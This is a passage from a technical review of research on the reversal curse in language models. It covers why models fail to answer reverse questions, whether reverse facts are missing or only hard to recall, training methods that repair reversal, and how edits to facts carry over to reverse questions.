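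To test the first cause, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. They adapted JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), in which a model predicts an internal representation instead of the next token. The lower layers turned each name into a vector. The upper layers had to predict the lower layers' vector for the object's name and distinguish it from the vectors of other entities in the same training batch. An entity therefore had the same representation as subject and as object. These models learned to reverse facts, but deeper models did so less well. Performance also fell as more entities shared each name token, to near zero in some deeper models when 20 entities shared a token.

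The remaining failures are evidence that the representations of different entities are entangled. Widening the network from 768 to 1,280 dimensions, which leaves more room to keep entities apart, helped a little. Wang and Sun then replaced the last feed-forward layer of the lower part with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each input, so that each name in effect had its own vector. This helped much more, with about the same number of effective parameters. But adding a memory layer to an ordinary next-word transformer did not enable it to reverse facts, so separating entities seems to help only once each entity has a single representation.

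These results show that a model can reverse facts when its design gives each entity one representation. They are weaker evidence that inconsistent representations cause ordinary models to fail at reversal. The JEPA version also replaced the usual loss with one that compares whole entities, and Wang and Sun inferred the inconsistency from the improvement without measuring it in ordinary models. They also note that they had to know in advance where in the network the entity's representation is, and that their memory layer would hinder learning when one thing has several names.

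When Ma and colleagues added their identity sentences to the training data of a Llama model with one billion parameters, it answered nearly all reverse questions if the names were one-token numbers, about half if the names had two tokens, and 10% if they had three. This pattern fits with entanglement, but longer names are also harder to produce, and numbers differ from ordinary names in other ways, so entanglement may not be the cause.

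### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two explanations mostly concern different failures. The argument from the loss explains why reading a sentence does not train its reverse, while Wang and Sun explain why a model fails to make up for this with a rule learned from other sentences.

The argument from the loss predicts that a model trained only on forward facts will fail to recall them in reverse, even when every entity has its own distinct vector. The ten-fact simulation by Ma and colleagues confirms this, as does an experiment in which Jeon and colleagues trained a one-layer next-word model on pairs of lower-case and upper-case letters, always in the same order. The model scored at least 99.8% in that order and 0.00% in the reverse order. Entanglement between similar names can't explain either result. But neither model saw examples of reversal, so Wang and Sun would not expect either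 to succeed.

Kitouni and colleagues did include such examples. They made up pairs of short token sequences and wrote a forward and a backward question for each pair. A next-word model trained on all the pairs and a subset of the questions correctly answered all of the remaining forward questions and none of the backward ones. Similar names can't explain this failure either, because no two sequences shared a token, but inconsistency could, because each sequence had more than one token.

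*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tested models that had learned the inverse relation by seeing both relations for other families. After reading "A is the father of B", the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" with B more than 95% of the time. They did much worse when given B and asked for A. The argument from the loss predicts this, because B still comes after A in the first question and its answer. Wang and Sun's account also predicts the failure, since the names in this experiment were three tokens long, with each token drawn from a pool of only 100.

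The accounts disagree about whether a next-word model must see A after B in training before it can answer with A. Zhu and colleagues suggest it might. They trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs of single-token entities in both orders and another 60 pairs in one order. Averaged over ten runs, the model did no better than guessing on the reverse questions for those 60 pairs. Wang and Sun also used single-symbol entities, but their models succeeded on reverse questions.

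Differences between the experiments may explain this. Wang and Sun taught the rule with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities and trained for three million steps. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each entity in the 60 test pairs appears in only one training sentence, so the model never had to predict the entity that a reverse question asks for. In Wang and Sun's data, an entity could be the subject of one fact and the object of another. If every entity took part in all six relations, only about one reverse question in 32 would ask for an entity the model had never had to predict.

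This difference probably matters, because *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which compared training objectives on four reversal benchmarks, found that a model answers reverse questions only if training explicitly requires it to predict the original subject. Ma and colleagues' identity sentences also require this, since "The name of Alice is Alice" ends with Alice. But no one has repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment while changing only the number of pairs or only the roles of the entities, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

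### Facts that people write in both orders

Ordinary text often states a fact both ways, as with Paris and France. The argument from the loss predicts that a model trained on both sentences will answer questions in both directions, and that each sentence trains its own association. Zhu and colleagues looked for these separate associations in their 24-layer model by measuring how much each entity, presented alone, raised the score of its partner. For the 140 pairs trained in both orders, the increase was large in both directions. For the other 60 pairs, it was large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. A model that answers questions in both directions may therefore have learned each direction separately.

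A fact is probably more likely to appear in both orders if people mention it often. Suppose one mention in ten gives a fact in the reverse order, and mentions are independent. A fact with 50 mentions then has about a 0.5% chance of never appearing in reverse, while a fact with three mentions has a 73% chance. The gap in accuracy between forward and reverse questions should therefore be largest for rarely mentioned facts. Some kinds of text also use only one order. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of footballers that always lists the name before the nationality and playing position, so a model could memorise every entry and still fail to name a player who fits a description.

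If texts usually mention a celebrity before the parent, as Berglund and colleagues suppose, a question that goes from parent to child starts with the less famous person, about whom the model has read less. Next-word training should therefore make this question harder. This is only a prediction, since none of these experiments tested how the gap between the two directions changes with how often real text mentions a person. GPT-4 names celebrities' parents more accurately than it names the parents' children, which is consistent with the prediction, but Berglund and colleagues chose those pairs from among the most popular celebrities.

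Even where the model did learn the reverse association, an unfamiliar name may produce too weak a key to retrieve it.

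## Is the reverse fact missing, or only hard to recall?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no association leading from her name to his, or it may have one that the question fails to trigger. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. The near-zero reversal scores of 2023 came from models trained on invented facts stated in only one order, so a missing association is the natural explanation. For real facts in recent models, Calderon and colleagues argue that the association exists but the models fail to recall it.

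### Real facts in recent models

Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The subject of each fact is the entity the passage mentions first, and the object is mentioned later. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The forward question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks which band he formed with the former Friends Again members.

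The researchers tested 13 models, from the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 up to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered every question eight times, and it counted as knowing a fact in one direction if it was right more than half the time on each of two wordings. In a separate test of whether a model had "encoded" the fact at all, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the object and asked it to continue the text or answer a question at that point. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering immediately.

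Part of the shortfall came from direction. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 knew 82.9% in the forward direction and 74% in reverse, and every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of this kind. Two changes to the test shrank it:

- With four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.
- When GPT-5 could think first, meaning that it generated intermediate text before its answer, it gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap narrowed in nine of the 13 models, and the exceptions were mostly Gemma models.

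Calderon and colleagues reason that a model without the reverse association should do badly on reverse questions in any format. Since the models recognise the right answer when it is shown to them, the researchers conclude that the reversal curse is "a recall phenomenon rather than a lack of bidirectional association".

The gap looks robust, since it remained when the analysis included facts the models had not encoded and when it compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. But the encoding test runs only in the forward direction. It has no reverse version because the text before the object usually contains the subject, often as the page title. The 95% to 98% result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can get from Bobby Paterson to his band.

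No one outside the companies knows in which orders the models' training texts stated these facts. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal, so many of GPT-5's correct reverse answers may come from texts that stated the fact in the reverse order. Calderon and colleagues also sometimes added a detail to a reverse question so that it had only one right answer. For example, they asked which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* opened at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model could answer that from what it knows about Cortellesi, without any association from the festival to the film.

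### Choosing an option with the forward fact alone

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may not have stored the reverse fact, because the question puts both entities in the prompt. Suppose a model has stored only the association from the band Love and Money to its bassist, Bobby Paterson. If asked which of four bands Paterson formed, it can recall the bassist of each and choose the band that matches.

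The options also shorten the calculation by Bayes' rule, which for an open question runs over every candidate. With four options A₁ to A₄, all equally likely beforehand, it has four terms:

p(Aᵢ | B) = p(B | Aᵢ) / [p(B | A₁) + p(B | A₂) + p(B | A₃) + p(B | A₄)].

Every term on the right-hand side is a forward probability. If the model gives Paterson a probability of 0.5 after the correct band and 0.01 after each of the three others, the correct band gets a probability of 0.5/0.53, or about 94%.

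The model does not need to write any of this out. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the hidden state at the last token of a subject's name already encodes many of the subject's attributes. Later layers could compare the attributes recalled at each option with the description in the question.

### What happens when the training order is known

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, gave multiple-choice questions to models whose training order they controlled. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, using the name-first and description-first sets and leaving out the people described in both orders. The score on open questions is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response, so common words can add a few points. Each multiple-choice question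 had four options, with the wrong ones drawn from the same group of people, so guessing scores about 25%. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the six models.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | Name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
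| Description, then name | Name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description, then name | Description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

After name-first training, the models could almost never produce the name from the description, but they picked it from four options about as often as they picked the description when given the name. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern in real facts, but here the models had never read the reverse order.

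After description-first training, the models could name the person when asked directly, yet could not choose the same name from a list. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 62% to 76% on multiple choice after name-first training and 24% to 27% after description-first training.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' habit of starting from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and the names were only in the options, the models began the fact with a name in 70% to 97% of cases. For example, one model was trained on the sentence that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton. An analysis of attention also found that names influenced the answer more than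 descriptions did in the middle and later layers. The habit may come from ordinary text, since the name was the subject in 76.9% of a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name.

This pattern is hard to get rid of. Description-first scores stayed near chance after 20 training passes over the data instead of three, and after adding worked multiple-choice questions about other people. The pattern also held with names about as many tokens long as the descriptions, and in a second set of invented facts about book titles and their plots.

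Lin and colleagues conclude, much as Calderon and colleagues do, that the reversal curse is probably a failure of backward recall. The models' success with name-first facts shows that they can use the equivalence of "A is B" and "B is A" when both entities are in the prompt. But the description-first results make it unlikely that the multiple-choice test detects a stored two-way link, which should exist whichever entity came first in training. The test is also unlikely to be detecting a loose association between name and description, since the two appeared side by side equally often in both groups. Recognition worked only where the model had learned to go from the name to the description, which is the association it would need to check a list of names.

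The third row of the table also shows that a low multiple-choice score does not mean the fact is missing. Those models had stored the route from description to name, since they could produce the name in answer to open questions. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of gap in two Llama 2 models they trained by blank filling. On name-first facts, accuracy on open reverse questions rose to about 90%, but the models scored only 52% to 55% when choosing the name from four options.

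Writing out the recalled fact raised the scores of three of the four models from about 67% to over 95% when the question gave one name and asked for its description. But when the question gave a description and four names, it lowered scores from 65–72% to 33–60%. This is probably because the model had to commit to one name before it had recalled anything about the others, and then attached the question's description to that name.

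### Thinking as a way of proposing and checking

The gains from thinking raise the same difficulty. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for them: more varied answers, inference from other facts, and better access to the stored fact. They rule out the first for models trained to think, because thinking made those models' correct answers more consistent. They prefer the third because thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, but fewer than 20% of those it had not encoded.

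For reverse questions, however, a model could instead propose a band, recall its bassist, and try another band if the bassist is wrong. This strategy uses the forward fact, which is what the encoding test measures, so it would help far more with encoded facts than with others. A reliable check would also make answers more consistent. The evidence from Calderon and colleagues is therefore consistent with both this strategy and better access to a stored reverse fact.

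Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, studied thinking about facts whose training text is known. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts by fine-tuning, showed it examples of useful reasoning about such facts, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Some reversals could also be inferred from other facts, as in the hierarchy of categories from Lampinen and colleagues, but strict reversals, such as those about the invented celebrities, could not.

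Thinking helped a lot when the model had a second route to the answer. On strict reversals, it beat answering at once, but the model still did far worse than with the training text in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the gain to generating names and verifying them, and say that thinking "does not unlock direct knowledge inversion". They had made generating the right name easier by training the model to produce randomly chosen names from the set, but its verification was still unreliable.

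These results are for newly taught facts. GPT-5 nearly closed its gap on real-world facts, possibly because of better checking or because it learned reverse associations from other texts.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The direct test would be to change the forward association and see whether the model still recognises the reversed fact. An experimenter would teach a model invented facts, some in one order and some in both, and confirm that it could pick the right name for a description in multiple choice. If one fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", the experimenter would edit the model so that her name led to a different film, then ask who directed "A Journey Through Time", with Barrington among the options.

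If the model recognises Barrington by checking each name, it should reject her after the edit to the forward association. If it has a stored association from the film to her, it should still choose her. The facts taught in both orders serve as a control, since the model should still answer the open reverse question about those. If it doesn't, the edit has damaged more than the forward association. Multiple-choice questions about people whom the edit did not touch would show whether accuracy had dropped in general. The same test would work in any model with public weights, using real facts that the model can recognise in reverse but not produce.

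Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Lin and colleagues come near it with their description-first models, which never learned to go from name to description and scored at chance on recognition. Berglund and colleagues also found no trace of a reverse association in their log-probability test. This evidence favours a missing association for facts that a model has read in only one order, but the question is open for real facts in large models. Some editing studies ask an edited model yes-or-no questions about the reversed fact, but such a question names both entities, so a "yes" is as ambiguous as a correct multiple-choice answer.

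### What a deletion or edit would have to reach

If a developer wants a model to forget that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, and the weights hold only the association from Cruise to Pfeiffer, removing that association is enough. The model could then no longer name Cruise's mother, pick Cruise from a list when asked for Pfeiffer's son, or confirm him as a guess while thinking. An edit that gave Cruise a different mother would also change answers to reverse multiple-choice questions, although the model still couldn't answer the open reverse question.

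If the weights also hold an association from Pfeiffer to Cruise that is hard to trigger, deleting the fact requires removing that association too. An open-ended question about who Pfeiffer's son is would then be a poor test of the deletion, because the model already failed it beforehand. The model might still give Cruise's name if it had answer options, a more helpful prompt or time to think.

A fact is harder to remove if the model was trained on it in both orders. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained to answer both ways still store the forward and reverse facts far apart in their feed-forward layers, so a small change aimed at one may well miss the other. The remaining association could also help restore the removed answer. Asked for Cruise's mother, a model that had lost the forward association might still generate Pfeiffer as one of several candidates, use the reverse association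 to identify Tom Cruise as her son, and give her name.

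## Do training methods that repair the reverse answer create one shared fact or a second copy?

Several training methods get a model to answer reverse questions about facts it has read only with A before B. Most of them train the model to predict A when B is already in the context, which ordinary next-word training on the same text does not do. The repaired model might store one record of the fact and use it to answer both questions, or it might keep its old association from A to B and gain a separate one from B to A. Correct answers in both directions are consistent with either possibility.

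### Putting B before A

The most direct repair is to add reversed text to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. Plain word-by-word reversal scrambles names, so in one version they kept names whole. "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" then becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise", and during training the model has to predict Cruise after Pfeiffer. They compare the reversed text to a second language, because the model learns the fact in that text and then has to use it in ordinary English.

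These 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but the results show which parts of the method matter. In an artificial task, where the model saw half of the facts in both orders and had to reverse the rest, ordinary training scored 0%. With five-word names, word-by-word reversal scored 2%, and reversal with the names kept whole scored 100%. After fine-tuning on invented people, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters named the person from the description 89.7% of the time, against 0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Reversing random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised this to 99.0%. When the reverse answer was a description, reversing random chunks scored 70%, while keeping only the names whole scored 6%.

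The gains were smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. Given a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text named the celebrity at least once in ten tries in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model that had processed the same number of tokens in the normal order.

Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with biographies of invented people. After reverse training with names kept whole, the model gave the full name 99.0% of the time when the question supplied all six attributes, but 0.0% of the time from the birth date alone. Some of these people may share a birth date, which would lower the score but not to zero. Reverse training did not hurt performance on forward questions, such as asking for a person's birth date. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model ties the name to all the attributes jointly because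 the name comes last in a reversed biography. The reverse association therefore seems to have its own key made up of several attributes, which a single shared record of name and birth date would not need.

### Hiding words

A trainer can also hide some of a text's words and have the model restore them, instead of reordering the text. Lv and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments with blank filling in GLM models gave the first evidence that the loss matters, also adapted Llama to this kind of training. Llama normally attends only to earlier words, so they let it attend in both directions during fine-tuning. Because the model had never attended to later words, they treated a word three places later as if it were three places earlier. They hid 15% of the tokens and used ordinary next-word prediction for about half of the training steps so that the model would still write fluently.

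At test time the models read from left to right as usual. Accuracy in naming an invented person from the description rose from 0% to 68% in the 7-billion-parameter model and to 72% in the 13-billion-parameter model. For facts stated in training with the description first, the method made the correct description more probable but hardly increased exact matches.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues proposed a newer method that needs no change to the attention. Each training example contains the fact twice, first with some words hidden and then in full, and the loss covers only the full version. If the hidden word is A, the model reads "___ is B" and then has to begin the full sentence with A. This is still next-word prediction, but B now comes before A in the sequence, so the method is in effect another way of reordering the text.

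Masked diffusion models learn by restoring words hidden at random, and they generate text by filling in a sequence of blanks over several passes, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion, on facts in one direction only. On celebrities and their parents, and on a set of general relations called T-REx, LLaDA answered 44% to 82% of reverse questions correctly and Dream 35% to 54%. Three next-word models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including one from the recent Qwen 3.5 family, answered 0% to 16%. Dream's results were less even than LLaDA's, and Jeon and colleagues suggest this may be because Dream started out as a next-word model.

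### Sentences that lead from a name to itself

The Identity Bridge recipe adds training sentences that lead from a name back to itself, without changing the loss or the order of the facts. Ma and colleagues proved that these sentences fill in the reverse weights of their one-layer model.

The reason is easiest to see for a single couple. Take four weights, with the input names in columns and the output names in rows:

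| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | g |
| Bob | l | m |

Here l holds the forward fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and g holds its reverse. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm that gradient descent keeps small is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|).

Suppose that fitting a training sentence requires a weight of 1. Forward training alone requires only l = 1 and, as before, leaves the reverse weight g at 0. The identity sentences also require f = m = 1. For g between 0 and 1, the norm is then √(4 + (1 − g)²), which falls from about 2.24 at g = 0 to its minimum of 2 at g = 1. This simplified calculation leaves out the wrong answers, which the full proof covers. The proof shows only that the right reverse answer scores above all the others.

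When all four weights are 1, the matrix has rank one, so a single component reads either name and writes both. The relation in the question then determines which name the model answers with. Of all the repairs, this comes closest to creating one shared fact, because removing the component would remove both answers. But the forward answer depends on how the component reads Alice and writes Bob, and the reverse answer on how it reads Bob and writes Alice, so a precise edit could still change one answer without changing the other.

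The plain recipe was not enough for real models. Ma and colleagues paired real first names at random into 100 couples and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not teach it any reversals. About 60% of the time, it repeated the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. The model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly when it was trained on three kinds of sentences: "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice," "The name of Alice's husband is Bob," and "The name of Bob is Bob." The second kind, which carries the forward fact, was repeated six times.

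Ma and colleagues explain the difference as generalisation from shared properties. The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, then applies what it knows about Alice's husband to Bob, including who his wife is. The method is sensitive to weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Reverse accuracy was 55% at the best setting, but 12% at the lowest and 33% at the highest setting tested. Ma and colleagues evaluated the Llama model by its answers, so their support for a shared component comes only from the one-layer theory.

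### Looking for one entry or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it becomes able to give the reverse answer. They compared ordinary next-word training with masked training and with Pan and colleagues' method, next-word training with a masked context. In each benchmark, the models saw some facts in both orders, which taught them that the relations are reversible, and were then tested on the reverse of facts they had seen only forwards.

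For the simplest benchmark, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sentences of three symbols (entity, relation, entity), built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations with their inverses. Another benchmark used comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. For these two, Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. They used BERT-Large, an early Google model with 340 million parameters that was pretrained by filling in blanks, for the masked training, and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters for the masked context.

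| Benchmark | Masked training | Next-word training with masked context | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given ordinary next-word training scored close to zero on the reverse questions. Masked training did better than the masked context on both language benchmarks, but this may be due to differences between the models rather than the training method.

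The last column shows an ablation in which Coda-Forno and colleagues still hid the relation and B but never hid A. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks. With a masked context, the model still had to write A at the start of the full sentence, but it could copy A from the version it had just read. Reverse accuracy therefore depended on the model having to work out A from B, and seeing the two together with attention running both ways was not enough.

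They then varied which parts of the sentence training could hide, using the simple reversals. With a masked context, any variant that sometimes hid A produced some correct reversals. With masked training, only hiding both A and B worked reliably, and it is unclear why.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a masked model on forward sentences in which they hid A or the relation but never B, and then asked it for B given A. It scored 0%, although B had been visible in every training example. If a single record served both directions, learning to get from B to A would also have taught the model to get from A to B, so this result is evidence against a single record. But part of the failure may be because the model never had to fill the last position in a sentence during training, and so had no practice at predicting anything there.

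The repaired models learned more than a loose link between the two words. After reading that femp are more dangerous than glon, a model that only associated the words would complete "glon are more dangerous than" with femp, but none of the repaired models did. This test is more convincing for the nonsense words than for the simple reversals, where each entity was also the subject of its own facts, so the models had another answer to the wrong question.

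### Distances and difference vectors

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal states behind the two answers. They measured the cosine distance between the keys in each feed-forward layer at the position where the model produces its answer. This distance is small when two vectors point in similar directions. In both kinds of repaired model, the state behind the forward answer was far from the state behind the reverse answer. For the masked model, they also compared the state for a sentence with B hidden to the state for the same sentence with B visible. Those two states were much closer together than the states for the forward and reverse facts, which were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

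Even if the two states are far apart, a model might get from any fact to its reverse by applying the same step, much as the difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" in older word embeddings resembles the difference between "queen" and "woman". To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted each reverse state from its forward state. They also subtracted the state of another fact, which had the same subject, the same relation, or neither. They then tested whether a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of difference apart.

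With a masked context, it did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated or had the same relation. In the masked models, it failed mainly when the other fact had the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the forward and reverse facts separately, with no reusable step that leads from one to the other.

Both measurements fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The distances are averages over only 20 facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues point out, so it would have missed a nonlinear rule for reversing facts. The pretrained models were small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. The two tests also gave conflicting results about how the entries are organised. Measured by distance, the models with a masked context group facts by subject more strongly, but the classifier results suggest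 that the masked models do.

Measuring at the answer position also favours a finding of separate entries, because the forward question has to produce B there and the reverse question A. A layer that helps write two different words needs different keys for them, even if the model holds the fact only once, for instance in the vector for one of the entities. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that a shared fact should still bring its two directions closer to each other than to unrelated facts. This is reasonable but assumes that the sharing would show up in those states. They also did not change the forward association to see whether the reverse answer survived, as the definition of a copy requires. Their strongest evidence for two entries is that accuracy closely followed the prediction target.

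### Why masked diffusion models do better

Practice at filling in a hidden A in one word order does not by itself explain success in the other. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by showing where a one-layer masked diffusion model stores what it learns. The score it gives to answer A at a blank is a sum over the visible words x:

score(A) = Σ α(x) · Y(A, x).

The weight α(x) is the share of attention from the blank to the word x, and Y(A, x) is a stored number that measures how strongly x supports the answer A. Position affects α but not Y if the model encodes position the way most current models do.

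Suppose that training shows the model "___ is B" and the hidden word is A. One gradient step of size η on the stored numbers raises Y(A, B) by

η · α(B) · (1 − p(A)),

and lowers Y(C, B) for every wrong answer C. The question "B is ___" draws on the same Y(A, B), multiplied by a different attention weight. If the blank gives B half of its attention in training and p(A) is 0.01, the stored number rises by about 0.5η. If it gives B 30% of its attention in the reversed sentence, the score of A rises there by about 0.15η. Jeon and colleagues prove that, to first order, the change in the numbers stored for B always lowers the loss on the reversed sentence.

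This works only if the blank attends to B whether B comes before or after it. With rotary position encoding, which LLaDA and Dream use, the attention scores before and after reversal are positively correlated, though the proof relies on a statistical assumption that Jeon and colleagues call an idealisation. Another scheme, ALiBi, only adds a penalty for distance, so the correlation is perfect. Older models add a position vector to the word's own vector, so the stored support for A varies with B's position.

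Jeon and colleagues tested these predictions by training a one-layer masked diffusion model on the letter pairs that their next-word model never reversed, with filler symbols around each pair. In ten-token sequences, the model got 11.5% of the reversed pairs right with learned absolute positions, 43.1% with rotary encoding and 99.8% with ALiBi. In 20-token sequences, the figures were 27.8%, 55.7% and 99.5%. Position encoding cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT also uses learned absolute positions and reversed 86.4% of the invented celebrities after masked training. However, BERT's training, unlike the letter model's, included other facts in both orders.

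The theory shows that two word orders share one number, which is less than a whole fact. Jeon and colleagues use "forward" and "reverse" for two word orders in which the model has to find the same A from the same B. Finding B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A). In the small memory that held the capitals of France and Japan, these two numbers are the separate 1s that link Paris and France. Next-word training on "A is B" fills in only Y(B, A), whereas random masking trains both numbers because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. The masked diffusion model therefore has two trained conditionals, each of which works in either word order.

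The stored number also does not depend on the relation. Y(A, B) raises the score of A wherever B is visible, so on its own it would make a model more likely to reverse statements that should not be reversed, such as "John is tall". Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not explain how a model learns which reversals are valid. The models that never wrote femp after the wrong question must have used the relation in some other way.

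The evidence from larger models has the same gap. While fine-tuning LLaDA, Jeon and colleagues found that the gradients for the two word orders pointed in similar directions, and that the probability of the right reverse answer rose throughout. But both gradients concern finding A from B, so their similarity doesn't show whether the model stores the association from A to B in the same weights. Testing that would mean comparing the gradients for "___ is B" and "A is ___". The one-layer model needs no such test, because it stores the two associations as separate numbers.

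## What happens to the reverse question when a fact is edited or deleted?

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it completes "Paris is the capital of" with "England" instead of "France". If the edit carried over to the reverse question, the model would also answer "What is the capital of England?" with "Paris" instead of "London". This example comes from BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023). Edited models almost always pass the forward question but almost never the reverse one. The formula behind the ROME editing method predicts both results.

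### What an edit does to other keys

ROME adds ΔW = d kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) to one feed-forward matrix. In this edit, k is the key for Paris and d is the change vector that turns France into England. At every token of every later prompt, the matrix receives some key k′, and its output changes by

ΔW k′ = d (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = α d, where α = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k.

The edited key itself has α = 1.

Keys with two components make this concrete. Let the first component respond mainly to Paris and the second mainly to England, and let C have 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, which means that the two components tend to be large together in ordinary text. If the key for Paris is k = (3, 1), then kᵀC⁻¹ = (5/3, −1/3) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 14/3, so a key k′ = (k′₁, k′₂) has

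α = (5k′₁ − k′₂) / 14.

Suppose also that adding d to the output raises the score of "England" by 7, lowers the score of "France" by 7 and doesn't change the scores of other words.

| Prompt | Key | α | Score of "England" | Score of "France" | Scores of "Paris" and "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of | (3, 1) | 1 | +7 | −7 | 0 |
| Paris is the political center of which country? | (3, 2) | 0.93 | +6.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
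| What is the capital of England? | (1, 3) | 0.14 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The reverse question barely triggers the edit because it uses the key for England, not the key for Paris. The plain overlap between the two keys is fairly large (6, against 10 for the Paris key with itself), but C⁻¹ reduces the weight of the part that ordinary keys share.

A larger α would not help, because d is the wrong vector for this question. Even at α = 1, the edit would push the model towards answering "England" when asked for England's capital, and it would not raise "Paris" relative to "London". Changing that answer requires a change vector that raises "Paris" and lowers "London", written at the key for England. This is why Meng and colleagues needed two edits to change both directions.

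In a real model, later layers process d before it affects any word's score, so the effects are less tidy than in the table. But ROME chooses the new value for its effect on the word "England" after a prompt about Paris, and the search does not optimize for the answer "Paris".

Real keys also overlap little across directions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured α for 1,000 BAKE edits in LLaDA, one of the masked diffusion models that Jeon and colleagues studied. They took the position in each prompt where α was largest. It averaged about 0.61 on paraphrases of the edited statement and 0.08 on reverse questions. On prompts about other subjects, from a different benchmark, it averaged 0.03. The reverse question therefore triggers the edit only slightly more than a prompt about something else. (Researchers can compute the same fraction for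 a question and its translation.)

### Which relations have a reverse answer

An edit that doesn't change the reverse answer has failed only if that answer should have changed. Xu and colleagues sort relations into four classes, by whether a subject can have one or many objects and whether an object can have one or many subjects. "Apple developed the iPhone" is one-to-many, since a company can develop many products but each product, in this scheme, has one developer. "*The Trial* was written by Kafka" is many-to-one, since many books can share an author.

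For one-to-one and one-to-many relations, the open reverse question has one right answer, and an edit makes the old answer false. If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, London no longer is. For many-to-one and many-to-many relations, the reverse question has several right answers, and they usually all remain right after a new fact is added. If an edit makes Kafka the author of one more book, *The Castle* is still a right answer to "What did Kafka write?"

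A yes-or-no version makes sense for all four classes. Whatever the relation, if a book is by Kafka, then the answer to "Did Kafka write it?" is yes. BAKE therefore has two parts:

- 4,694 edits across 25 one-to-one and one-to-many relations, each with an open reverse question and a yes-or-no one.
- 3,184 edits across 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, with only a yes-or-no question.

All the new facts are false, so a model cannot have learned them in training. Xu and colleagues also checked the open reverse question before editing and kept an edit only if the model favoured the old answer (London) over the new one (Paris).

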